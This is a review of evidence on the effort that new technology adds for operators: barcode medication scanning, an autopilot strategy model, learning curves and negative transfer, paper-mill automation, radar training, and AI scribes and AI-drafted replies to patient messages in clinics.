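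Copying bar codes is system tailoring because it let nurses keep preparing medicines away from the bed. Recording a dose early is task tailoring. Anaesthetists who rearranged their monitor generally regained information they had lost, but nurses who tailored the scanning system often gave up the check it was meant to provide.

### Whether rounds took longer

Most nurses in the surveys that Baysari and her co-authors reviewed thought scanning would prevent errors but take more time than paper. But when observers timed nurses, the time spent giving medicines did not change in some studies and fell in several others. There was also some evidence that nurses had more time for direct care, which rose from 26.1% to 29.9% of their tasks in one hospital.

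Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital, only one of which used scanning. Medication rounds took about as long on both wards, although scanning may have reduced the time for each dose. Nurses with scanners made fewer trips to the medicines room and checked patients' identities more often than nurses on the other ward, who did so 74% of the time. The wards may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that some nurses with scanners worked more thoroughly in about the same time.

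Nurses may have thought scanning was slower because they noticed the delays more than the savings. They have to stop the round when a code won't scan, but they don't notice the time saved by not writing a signature. A stopwatch average can also obscure a few very long delays among many quick scans. The nurses could therefore have been wrong about the total time but right about how often the system interrupted them.

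Some of the work also moved to pharmacists, whose time would not be counted in a study of medication rounds. The pharmacist who spent 17 minutes on a steroid order, for example, saved the nurses from having to interpret it. Baysari and her co-authors warned that Australian pharmacists might have to put bar codes on medicines themselves and type doctors' orders into the computer.

Research on electronic prescribing, in which doctors order medicines by computer, shows a similar shift. *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals' working practices*, a review, describes a study in which medication rounds took about as long as before, but nurses spent twice as much time on documentation. In another study, where the system linked prescribing with other steps in supplying and giving medicines, rounds became shorter but nurses needed more time for other medication tasks.

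More recent studies have not settled the question. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of 11 studies from six countries, includes reports of both delays and time savings. According to *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists in focus groups at a children's hospital said in 2026 that scanning saved time, partly because it replaced a second check by a colleague. A hospital that requires both the scan and the colleague's check would not get that saving.

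### Whether patients got fewer wrong medicines

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2010) is the best-known evidence that scanning reduces errors. It compared error rates at an academic medical centre before and after the centre introduced scanning together with an electronic medication record. Timing errors fell by 27%, and other errors fell by 41%.

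That is a large improvement in a part of hospital care where mistakes are hard to catch. The hospital introduced scanning and the electronic record together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. It also compared different periods without randomly assigning wards, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed too.

Baysari and her co-authors found less consistent results when they compared this study with others in which researchers observed nurses or reviewed medication records.

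| Where | Change in errors after scanning |
|---|---|
| Academic medical centre | 41% fewer errors other than timing, 27% fewer timing errors |
| Surgical ward in a community hospital | 50% fewer |
| Adult intensive care unit | 56% fewer, mainly because of fewer timing errors |
| Two wards in one study | 54% fewer on one, no change on the other |
| Two general wards and two intensive care units | No overall change, probably because timing errors increased |
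| Neonatal intensive care unit | More errors, because timing errors increased by 117% |

Much of the disagreement is about timing errors, in which a nurse gives a medicine too early or too late. Researchers differ on how early or late a dose must be to count as an error. Many late doses do no harm, but for some medicines a delay matters a great deal. An error total is therefore a poor measure of safety if it gives a late vitamin tablet the same weight as a dose given to the wrong patient.

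The evidence is more favourable for the errors that scanning can detect most directly. In one simulation, 39% of nurses gave medicines to the wrong patient when they checked by hand, compared with 8% when they used scanning. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (2025), the plan for a British study, summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong patient, drug, dose or route but has little effect on timing errors. Results varied considerably between studies, perhaps because hospitals set up and used their systems differently.

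Other ways of counting errors are less reliable. Several hospitals received fewer incident reports after introducing scanning, but these depend on staff noticing a mistake and choosing to report it. Counting the computer's warnings overstates the number of errors, because many warnings are false alarms. At six hospitals, 42% of attempts to give a medicine set off a warning, and nurses overrode 78% of these. In another study, only 1% of warnings concerned an error that could have had severe consequences.

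These uncertainties also affect estimates of cost. One study of four community hospitals estimated that scanning cost about $2,000 for each harmful error it prevented, while treating the results of such an error cost $3,100 to $7,400. Scanning is worth the money on those figures, but the researchers used the computer's warnings to estimate how many errors it had prevented, and Baysari and her colleagues note that this method often overestimates the number.

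### How scanning can prevent errors and still disrupt work

Koppel's team found evidence of both effects at the same four hospitals. Over a year, 23,828 warnings apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, for example by choosing a different medicine. This was nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a medicine or identified a patient. In the month of records the team analysed, nurses gave about 100 of every 1,000 medicines without a confirming scan.

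Nurses have to scan hundreds of medicines for each warning that changes their minds. Nearly all the other scans only confirm what they already knew, and some take several attempts. Scanning can be well worthwhile and still feel like a nuisance to nurses, because they do this work on every round and it benefits only a few patients, who may never learn that they nearly received the wrong medicine.

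The errors that scanning prevents are also different from the problems it creates. If a tired nurse picks up a similar-looking packet, the computer can easily detect the slip by comparing the packet's code with the order. In the chest-pain case, the nurse knew that the order existed and that the patient needed the medicine, but the system displayed neither fact.

Researchers who count errors may miss that kind of disruption. The patient with chest pain received a medicine that the doctor had ordered, so researchers counting wrong drugs and wrong patients would have recorded the dose as correct. Patterson and her co-authors noticed the case because they were looking at how the nurse worked. Their study was not designed to measure how many errors scanning prevented.

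Workarounds cancel the benefit of scanning only if they are so frequent, or so concentrated on the riskiest doses, that the check rarely operates when a nurse has made a mistake. Nurses who scan the packet but skip the wristband can still find out that they have the wrong drug. The hospitals where errors fell probably had workarounds too, so their error rates reflect scanning as nurses used it. Errors might have fallen further if the equipment had been easier to use as intended.

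## When a new task repays the effort of using and learning it

Nurses have to scan medicines whether or not scanning saves them time. Operators of many other devices can decide whether using them is worth the effort. They have to set up or switch on the device each time, and they also have to learn a changed procedure, which takes most of its effort at the beginning.

A device can be easy to learn but tedious to use, or the reverse. Most drivers learn to enter a destination into a car's navigation system within minutes, but they have to enter one for every trip. A keyboard shortcut takes almost no effort to use once learned, but a person may need many attempts to remember it.

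### The effort of switching on an aid

Suppose an aid takes 12 seconds to set up and then saves the operator 0.3 seconds of attention for every second it runs. With these invented numbers, the operator recovers the setup time after 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 seconds of use. An operator who needs the aid for only 20 seconds loses 6 seconds overall, and one who needs it for ten minutes gains 168 seconds.

An aid that needs supervision has to run longer before it saves time overall. If the operator spends 0.1 seconds checking it for every second it runs, the saving falls to 0.2 seconds per second and the break-even point moves from 40 seconds to 60. If one setup in five also fails and the operator has to repeat it, the average setup takes 15 seconds and the break-even point rises to 75 seconds. An interruption can add even more time, because the operator may have to repeat the whole setup afterwards.

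The rule also treats every second as equally valuable, which is rarely true. Twelve seconds of typing matters little to a pilot at cruising altitude but a great deal just before landing. And the operator has to guess how long the aid will be useful, which is difficult when the next demand could arrive at any moment.

### The autopilot that nobody used as intended

A helicopter simulation shows how these costs can make a working autopilot unattractive. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991; journal version 1993), Kirlik analysed the behaviour of five people who each flew a simulated scout helicopter alone.

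In each 30-minute mission, the participants searched 100 square miles of partly forested land for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. Most instructions were routine, such as an order to load cargo. A few dealt with emergencies, in which a slow response made the participant more likely to lose one of the helicopters for the rest of the mission.

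Participants could fly the scout with a joystick or use the autopilot. To engage the autopilot, they moved a cursor to a destination on a map and pressed a button. The autopilot then steered around the trees, but it flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel. If a participant stopped flying by hand to type, the scout coasted to a halt and hovered.

The designers expected people to fly by hand most of the time, engage the autopilot before typing, and take over again afterwards. That would have combined the speed of manual flight with the autopilot's ability to keep the scout moving while the person typed. None of the five people did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

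Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. In the worst case, a person would have spent 10 seconds engaging the autopilot to type for 5. In an emergency, those 10 seconds also delayed the command to the other helicopter.

### When leaving it off is the better strategy

Kirlik built a mathematical model to find out which strategy would have earned the most points. It was a Markov decision process, in which the best action depends only on the current situation. The model had four situations, defined by whether the scout was under manual or automatic control and whether the participant needed to type. In each one, the participant could choose manual control or the autopilot.

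The autopilot earned one point for each second it flew. A person flying by hand earned more or less than that, depending on skill, but earned nothing while typing. Setting up the autopilot also earned nothing, and if typing was urgent, each second of delay reduced the score. Kirlik assumed that a need to type arose after an average of 40 seconds, that typing took 10 seconds and that disengaging the autopilot took one second.

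Someone who earns 1.4 points a second by hand and never uses the autopilot would earn 56 points in 40 seconds of flying and nothing in the next 10 seconds of typing, an average of 1.12 points a second. If they switched to the autopilot for each typing session and setup took one second, they would earn the same 56 points by hand and another 10 while typing, for a total of 66 points in 52 seconds, or 1.27 a second.

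| Strategy | Points per second with a 1-second setup | Points per second with an 8-second setup |
|---|---|---|
| Always fly by hand | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Always use the autopilot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switch for typing, when delay costs nothing | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Switch for typing, when each second of delay costs 5 points | 1.17 | 0.44 |

Setup in the experiment took about 8 seconds on average. With setup that long, the designers' intended strategy was no better than flying by hand even when the typing could wait, and it was by far the worst choice when the typing was urgent. When the penalty for delay was high, Kirlik found that switching was best only if setup took a second or less.

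The model also explains why someone might leave the autopilot on all the time even if they fly better by hand. A person who always flies by hand leaves the scout standing still for 10 of every 50 seconds, so they have to earn at least 25% more than the autopilot while they are flying to make up for the lost time. Anyone with a smaller advantage does better by engaging the autopilot once and leaving it on.

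Kirlik concluded that the three participants who stuck to one kind of control may have been acting sensibly. The two who alternated may have been too, since they seemed to fly by hand when they needed to be precise, because the map cursor was too coarse to place a destination close enough to the cargo. Kirlik also cited an earlier aircraft simulation by Berg and Sheridan in which people were reluctant to use an autopilot because engaging it took too much time and effort.

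These results are evidence about which strategies would have been worthwhile, but they come from a very small group. The model doesn't show that the participants weighed the benefits and drawbacks this way, and Kirlik did not offer it as an account of how they thought. Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay and so tried several values. The model treats every typing session as equally urgent, but a real participant could have used the autopilot for routine messages and skipped it in emergencies. With an 8-second setup, though, being selective would have gained the participant almost nothing.

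Operators can also leave an aid off when they would do better with it on. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that research has found people often use automated aids too little and often rely on them too much. An unused aid therefore doesn't show whether the fault lies with the aid or with the operator's judgement, but it is a reason to measure how long setup takes and how long people then use the aid.

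Operators have more time to set up a display when their job is slower. *Augmenting the Operator Function Model with Cognitive Operations* (Lee and Sanquist, 2000) compared paper and electronic charts on large ships. The electronic chart plots the ship's position automatically, but mariners have to zoom, move the chart around, choose which features to display and check the quality of the satellite signal. Lee and Sanquist thought these tasks were unlikely to overload a well-trained mariner, because a ship's position changes slowly. They were more concerned that mariners would neglect some of the tasks, such as turning on the depth markers. Operators in nuclear control rooms had similarly gone without displays they needed.

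### The effort of learning a changed procedure

People generally get faster at a new procedure with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose an experienced operator's old method takes 10 seconds, and a new one takes 8 + 12/√n seconds on the nth use. The new method takes 20 seconds the first time and gradually approaches 8. These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve is typical of practised skills.

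The two methods take the same time when 12/√n equals 2, which happens at use 36. By then, the operator has spent 55 seconds more on the new method than the old one would have taken. Each later use saves a little time, but the new method's total time doesn't drop below the old one's until about use 127.

| Use | Time with the new method | Total time compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 seconds | 10 seconds behind |
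| 10 | 11.8 seconds | 40 seconds behind |
| 36 | 10.0 seconds | 55 seconds behind |
| 100 | 9.2 seconds | 23 seconds behind |
| 127 | 9.1 seconds | About even |
| 200 | 8.8 seconds | 78 seconds ahead |

Evaluators measuring speed at use 36 would correctly find the new method as fast as the old one, but operators might still say, also correctly, that they had lost time by using it so far. A trial that ended at use 20 would make the new method look like a failure, although it would eventually save almost two seconds per use.

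The time it takes to reach 127 uses depends on the job. A nurse who does the task 30 times a shift reaches that number in the fifth shift. An engineer who does it once a month needs more than ten years, and the hospital or plant may well have replaced the equipment by then.

Infrequent use causes a second problem, because people forget between uses. The formula includes the number of times the operator has used the method, but not the time since the last use. An engineer who returns to a procedure after a month may be slower than the last time, so the real break-even point could come much later than use 127, or never. This matters most for emergency procedures, which operators rarely use and need to get right the first time.

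The calculation is different for beginners because they have no practised method to give up. If the old method would take a beginner 10 + 12/√n seconds, the new one is two seconds faster from the first use. An organisation that tests a device on trainees and then gives it to experienced staff can therefore miss most of the time that experienced staff will lose by switching. Similarly, among the Continental pilots who moved to the 757, those who already knew the flight management computer found the change much easier.

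### The dip when people change methods

People who are good at one way of using an interface can slow down temporarily when they switch to another. Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues (2011), in *Dips and Ceilings*, describe this as two learning curves, one after the other. A person who has used a menu for years is close to the best speed the menu allows. A typed command may allow a higher speed, but the person starts again near the bottom of its curve.

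The dip can stop people from ever reaching the faster speed, because they decide whether to switch based on what they expect, and their first few tries show them only the new method's worst results. Scarr and colleagues write that people may stay with a slow method because they don't know about the faster one, think it will be hard to learn, or find the old one good enough. According to Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2014), people judge how efficient an interface is through trial and error, and their previous experience affects how long they need to learn it.

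Scarr and colleagues built a program called Blur to reduce the dip in performance. When a person clicked a button, Blur briefly showed the name of the command at the top of the screen, such as "Align Left". The person could then press the Escape key and type the first few letters of the name instead of looking for the button. Each typed command did the same thing as one click, so people did not have to plan the task differently.

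Twenty people tried the program while rearranging shapes in PowerPoint. They repeated each task twelve times, using at least four commands each time. When they could choose how to work, more than half tried typing commands on the first attempt, and all had tried it by the fifth. The attempt just after the switch took 20.9 seconds on average, and the one just before took 20.5.

That difference of 0.4 seconds probably understates how much switching slowed people down, because people who used only the mouse were also getting faster during their first few attempts. Those who switched to typing did not match them until the third attempt after the switch. Excluding the first attempt, people averaged 9.9 seconds when Blur was available and 9.7 seconds with the mouse alone. So even though the slowdown was small, twelve attempts were not enough for the switch to save time overall.

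The benefit appeared later. When asked to use Blur as much as possible, people took 6.8 seconds in their last few attempts, compared with 8.1 seconds at the same stage with the mouse. But this test always came after the mouse test, so practice with PowerPoint could explain some of the improvement.

PowerPoint's own keyboard shortcuts caused a much larger drop in performance. To align shapes to the left, for example, people had to press Alt and then H, G, A and L. Tasks took 20 seconds on average with these shortcuts, about twice as long as with the mouse, even though people used the shortcuts last and had the most practice with the program by then. Nobody had chosen to use the Alt shortcuts before the researchers required it, and some called them "painful" and "awful".

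Participants used a handful of commands over and over, could guess that the researchers were interested in Blur, and faced no penalty for being slow, so this result doesn't show that experts switch easily whenever a new method is well designed. In most jobs people have to remember far more. *Preview, Accept or Discard?* (2025), a paper on keyboard control, concludes from earlier studies that people are poor at memorising large sets of shortcuts. Scarr and colleagues raise the same doubt about an experiment by Grossman, in which the computer made people repeat each menu selection with its shortcut. The people in that experiment went on to use shortcuts for 73% of their selections, but knowing six shortcuts would have been enough to reach that figure.

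Learning is also less smooth than a formula suggests. Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, reanalysed studies of individual learners and found that their performance levelled off, fell and then jumped. They interpret the falls as periods when people were inventing and testing new methods, and the jumps as the point when one of those methods worked. When an experienced operator slows down, a supervisor can't tell from speed alone whether the operator is failing to adapt or finding a better strategy.

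### When old habits produce new mistakes

The learning curve described so far measures only time. Operators have a more serious problem, called negative transfer, when they carry out the old procedure on the new equipment and get a different result. Some of the Continental pilots also experienced this.

An accident in a steelworks after an interface change led Besnard and Cacitti (2005) to study negative transfer in an experiment, reported in *Interface changes causing accidents*. They start from the observation that experts inevitably reuse their old actions on a new device. Experts rely on schemas, which are stored patterns of what to do in familiar situations. Using a schema is somewhat less accurate than reasoning through each action, but it takes much less mental effort. This is usually worthwhile, since an operator who reasoned through every action from scratch would be too slow to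 do the job.

According to Besnard and Cacitti, a change becomes dangerous when operators mistake the new device for a familiar one and can go on using it that way. The danger is greatest when a familiar action has a different effect on the new device. Operators would realise that they had to learn the device if it looked completely different, and they would find out at once if their old actions had no effect.

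Suppose a machine's left button has always stopped the rollers and its right button has reversed them. A replacement machine has the buttons in the same places but swaps their functions. A novice has no habit to follow and has to read the labels. An expert who sees material jam presses the left button without looking, and the rollers reverse. The expert may know about the change and be able to explain it when asked, but presses the old button out of habit before recalling it.

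Experts can do worse than novices for a while, even though they understand the process far better, because their advantage comes from actions they no longer have to think about, and those are the hardest to stop. Novices work slowly enough to notice a label, and people expect them to need supervision, whereas experienced staff are more likely to get a short briefing and go straight back to work. The risk is probably greatest under time pressure, when experts depend most on habit.

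Similarity can therefore help or harm. Scarr and colleagues give the example of a marking menu, which arranges commands in a circle around the cursor. A beginner drags the mouse towards a command while looking at the circle, and an expert makes the same movement without looking. Because the beginner is already practising the expert's movement, performance dips very little. In the roller example, the movement is also the same, but its effect has changed. A designer who keeps a familiar layout also has to keep the controls' functions the same.

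Learning a new device can also make people worse at the old one. In *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, Raissi, Dimara and colleagues interviewed people who switched back and forth between systems, and these people most often reported trouble with typing. In a laboratory experiment, participants learned one abstract keyboard layout and then a different one. Even small differences between the two significantly reduced performance on the whole first layout, rather than only on the keys that had changed.

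Although an abstract keyboard is very different from a steelworks, the finding matters wherever an organisation replaces its equipment gradually. An anaesthetist may have a new monitor in one operating room and an old one in the next, and a pilot may fly two versions of an aircraft in the same month. The simple learning curve assumes that the operator stops using the old method. If they have to keep using both, each can interfere with the other, and the calculation should also include the time they lose on the old device.

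A few errors are enough to change the result. In the invented example, the operator recovered the lost time at about use 127. If old habits cause three mistakes and each takes 30 seconds to correct, the operator recovers it only at about use 211. If one of the mistakes injures someone, saved time cannot make up for it, and the organisation needs to compare the risk of injury, not the time, before and after the change.

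### Learning to run a paper mill from screens

Operators who learn a shortcut and don't like it can go back to the menu, but when a paper mill moves its controls to computers, the old way of working largely disappears. Operators lose the vibrations, sounds and smells that Lee and Seppelt describe, and have to judge the process from symbols on a screen.

The best-known account of this change is Shoshana Zuboff's study of pulp mills and several other workplaces in the 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of her book, describes operators who had spent years learning to check the pulp first-hand and now had to monitor it through a computer. The work became cleaner and safer, but their skills suddenly seemed unnecessary, and some operators depended on a machine they did not trust.

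Operators had to relearn the connection between the screen and the plant. In *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of the same book, an engineer explains that an operator who sees a dash on the screen has to relate it to a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high. Operators also wondered what pressing a button really did. They made do with closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk and with their own mental pictures. The cameras were a form of system tailoring because they restored some of what the operators used to see, though not the smell of the pulp or the feel of a machine running badly.

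Operators who adapted well to the screens could have a different difficulty. The Christian Science Monitor reports that some learned to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it also showed up on their screens. These operators had got through the learning curve and were probably quick at the new method. Their weakness would appear only when a sensor failed or something went wrong that no sensor measured.

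The break-even calculation doesn't handle this kind of change well. It compares two ways of doing the same task, but each way also provides information that the other doesn't, which timing the task would miss. An operator who walks the floor may notice a leaking pipe while checking the pulp, and an operator at a screen may compare readings from parts of the mill that nobody could visit at the same time.

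These accounts describe what workers and engineers told Zuboff and do not measure how long relearning took or how many operators managed it. They also come secondhand from reviewers, one of whom disagreed strongly with her conclusions. Still, losing direct contact with the process may plausibly have made the change harder for experienced operators than for people who had never worked on the floor. New operators also had to learn what the symbols meant, but they had not learned to rely on sights and sounds that were no longer useful.

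### A radar exam for the old equipment

Relearning takes longer if operators train for the wrong tasks. Lee and Sanquist's study of ship navigation found that 75% of 40 practice questions for the US Coast Guard's radar certification tested skills that had been automated. The practice questions were very similar to those in the exam, but the study did not analyse the exam itself.

A mariner using traditional radar has to observe another ship several times, at carefully timed intervals, to work out its course and speed by geometry. An automatic radar plotting aid does this calculation. It also shows how close the other ship will come, and when, and lets the mariner test a change of course before making it.

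Lee and Sanquist independently sorted the questions by the mental work they required. Thirty of the 40 asked for a straightforward calculation that the new equipment did automatically, such as finding another ship's true direction and speed. Four required both calculation and interpretation. Only six required interpretation alone, such as working out from another ship's lights which way it was facing.

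Training instructors told Lee and Sanquist about a mistake that shows why mariners still need to interpret what the new equipment displays. In a simulator, several mariners each control a ship, and two of the ships are on a collision course close to land. Some of the more advanced radars draw a safety zone around each ship. The zones make turning left look like the obvious choice, because it takes the ship away from both the land and the other vessel.

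The international rules for avoiding collisions require a turn to the right in that situation. The other ship will probably follow them and turn right, which puts the two ships back on a collision course. According to the instructors, these exercises often ended in a near miss or a collision, whereas mariners with standard radar seldom broke the rule. The safety zones were based only on each ship's current speed and direction, not on what the other mariner was likely to do next.

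Lee and Sanquist give no count of these exercises, so the instructors' reports cannot show how much more often mariners made the mistake with safety zones. The reports do show that sparing mariners the geometry can lead to errors that timing the task would not reveal, since a mariner could read the new display quickly and choose the wrong course within seconds.

Removing the 30 calculation questions would not necessarily have been the right response. Lee and Sanquist warn that navigational skills may decline when mariners need them only in rare but critical situations, and a mariner whose plotting aid fails has to fall back on the older method. Because mariners now use that method infrequently, their normal work gives them little practice at it. They need regular practice to maintain the skill, and that time is part of the effort the automation requires, even though they don't spend it using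 the new device.

Sanquist, Lee and Rothblum (2006) write in *Cognitive Analysis of Navigation Tasks* that the Coast Guard had no systematic way to determine which qualifications new equipment required. They proposed comparing the mental demands of each task when mariners do it by hand and with automation. They also note that automation sometimes gives one crew member tasks that two or more people used to share. That person may have to learn a colleague's old job as well as the new equipment, and a calculation that starts from one operator's practised method leaves out the colleague's job.

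## AI-drafted notes and messages in medical clinics

It is easier to tell whether an added task is worth the effort when a computer logs how long the job takes, as electronic health records do for doctors' paperwork. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) cite an average of 2.3 hours of documentation for every eight hours of patient care in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*.

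Generative AI tools now do some of this writing. AI scribes draft visit notes from recordings of consultations, and message-drafting tools suggest replies to patients' written questions. Clinicians remain responsible for the text and have to check it, as programmers do with AI-written code.

### What the tools remove and add

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how an AI scribe works at Stanford Health Care. The doctor records the conversation with a phone app. Within minutes after the recording ends, the software fills in the patient's history, the physical examination, the test results, and the doctor's assessment and plan. Another section of the note records that the doctor told the patient about the tool and reviewed the draft.

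A message-drafting tool writes a draft reply using the patient's question and details from the health record, such as medicines and upcoming appointments. The clinician sees the question and the draft together, and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank reply.

| | AI scribe | Message-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Work removed | Typing most of the note | Typing some or all of the reply |
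| Added before the draft | Asking for the patient's consent, starting the recording | Nothing |
| Added after the draft | Reading it, checking it against memory of the visit, editing it | Reading it as well as the question, deciding whether to use it, checking it against the record, editing it |

Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital in London, reported that 92% of patients and families consented to being recorded in a trial it led.

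Checking an AI-drafted note against memory is hard. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used an AI scribe called Abridge. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy order, which took place when a nurse came into the room. One clinician described a diagnosis as possible, but the draft stated it as definite.

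These mistakes are visible on the page, but to notice an omission, the clinician has to remember something the draft doesn't mention. Several clinicians said drafts left out symptoms they had asked about and the patient had denied. A doctor who reads such a note later can't tell whether anyone asked about those symptoms.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed notes from 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and seldom changed the writing style (7.2%).

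### Two randomised trials

Two randomised trials have compared AI scribes with clinicians' usual ways of writing notes. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025) assigned physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two scribes or to a control group. Afshar and Baumann (*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) gave a single scribe to clinicians at the University of Wisconsin in three waves and used those still waiting as the comparison group.

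| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 physicians in 14 specialties | 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| Scribe | DAX Copilot or Nabla | Abridge |
| How much they used it | 33.5% of visits with DAX, 29.5% with Nabla | Median of 71% of notes |
| Time in notes | 9.5% lower than control with Nabla, no significant change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day |
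| Reported burden | Task load lower by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale of 0 to 400 | Burnout lower by 0.44 points, on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The time saved per note at UCLA was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe might account for only 23 seconds of that. At that rate, a physician who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes.

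UCLA physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so these averages include many notes they wrote without them. The saving may be larger in visits where they used the scribe, though they may also have chosen visits that suited it. Heavier use is one plausible reason for the larger saving in Wisconsin.

In the Wisconsin trial, work outside normal hours also seemed to fall at first, but some extreme values were artefacts of converting the logs to a standard working day. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the top 3% of observations, the drop was about 11 minutes a day and no longer statistically significant. The saving in note time remained when they removed outliers.

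The trials provide less evidence about errors. UCLA physicians rated clinically significant inaccuracies as occurring "occasionally" on a five-point scale. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. The physicians also reported one mild safety event. The Wisconsin team gave 7,966 notes an average accuracy score of 4.44 out of 5. Neither rating shows how many notes contained a mistake or how many mistakes clinicians missed.

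Afshar and Baumann also warn that the vendor can update a scribe without notice, so the tool may work differently in week 15 than in week 2. Clinicians who have learned where one version tends to go wrong may then look for the wrong errors.

### Measured time and reported relief

Larger studies without random assignment also find modest time savings. Rotenstein and her co-authors compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, the scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall. Clinicians with access saw about one extra patient every two weeks. At four of the five institutions, these clinicians had opted in, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

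Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly in the main analysis. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites another study, of 99 clinicians, in which documentation took less time per patient but clinicians spent more time in the record after hours. These results only weakly support the hope that a scribe will let doctors finish earlier.

Studies without a comparison group can exaggerate how much time digital scribes save, because clinicians often get faster without them. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per note. Non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes.

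Logs can also omit work done away from the record. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without it. Total time per patient, including preparation and paperwork, was 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians did look at the patient for more of the consultation, 77.1% of the time with the scribe and 69.6% without it.

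Clinicians tend to estimate larger time savings than logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants surveyed reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The survey included everyone and the logs only frequent users, but frequent users should have saved the most, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gap.

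Reports of relief are more consistent, with some exceptions. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes at work could have contributed. The study that recorded a saving of 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout.

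In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. At UCLA, both scribe groups reported a lower task load, but the range of plausible values for Nabla just included no change. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, nevertheless reports the reduction as significant for both scribes. It rates the evidence that scribes save documentation time as low-certainty.

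### Replies to patients' messages

Message-drafting tools have been less successful at saving time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 test of one at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to start using the tool immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who did not take part. The physicians sent 10,679 replies during the study.

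With the tool, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer. The 5.9% fall in reply time was not statistically significant. Reading time ran from opening the message to starting a reply, so it included reading the draft and deciding whether to use it.

The two percentages apply to different amounts of time. Before the tool was introduced, the physicians who started using it right away typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying. From those baselines, the changes amount to about 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer seconds of replying.

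One test message shows why the saving was so small. A patient wrote that their knee had improved but their elbow hurt, and the tool produced a 103-word draft that suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician thought an X-ray was unlikely to show much and wanted to examine the elbow first. The final reply was 59 words long and kept only the draft's opening sentence, about the knee. The physician had to read the whole draft and reject its advice to get that sentence.

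*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in 2024. Clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies but often deleted nearly all of it. They kept a meaningful amount of the draft in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

| Median time | Blank reply | Draft mostly discarded | Draft at least partly kept |
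|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing the reply | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who kept some of the draft saved time on writing, but they spent about that much extra time before they started to write. Total times did not differ significantly. Clinicians chose when to use the draft, so the three groups of messages may also have differed in difficulty.

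Replies that kept some of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies started from a blank message. Patients therefore got longer replies for about the same clinician time, but the study did not measure whether they preferred them. Some physicians in Tai-Seale's study valued the drafts' sympathetic tone, while others found it "overly nice".

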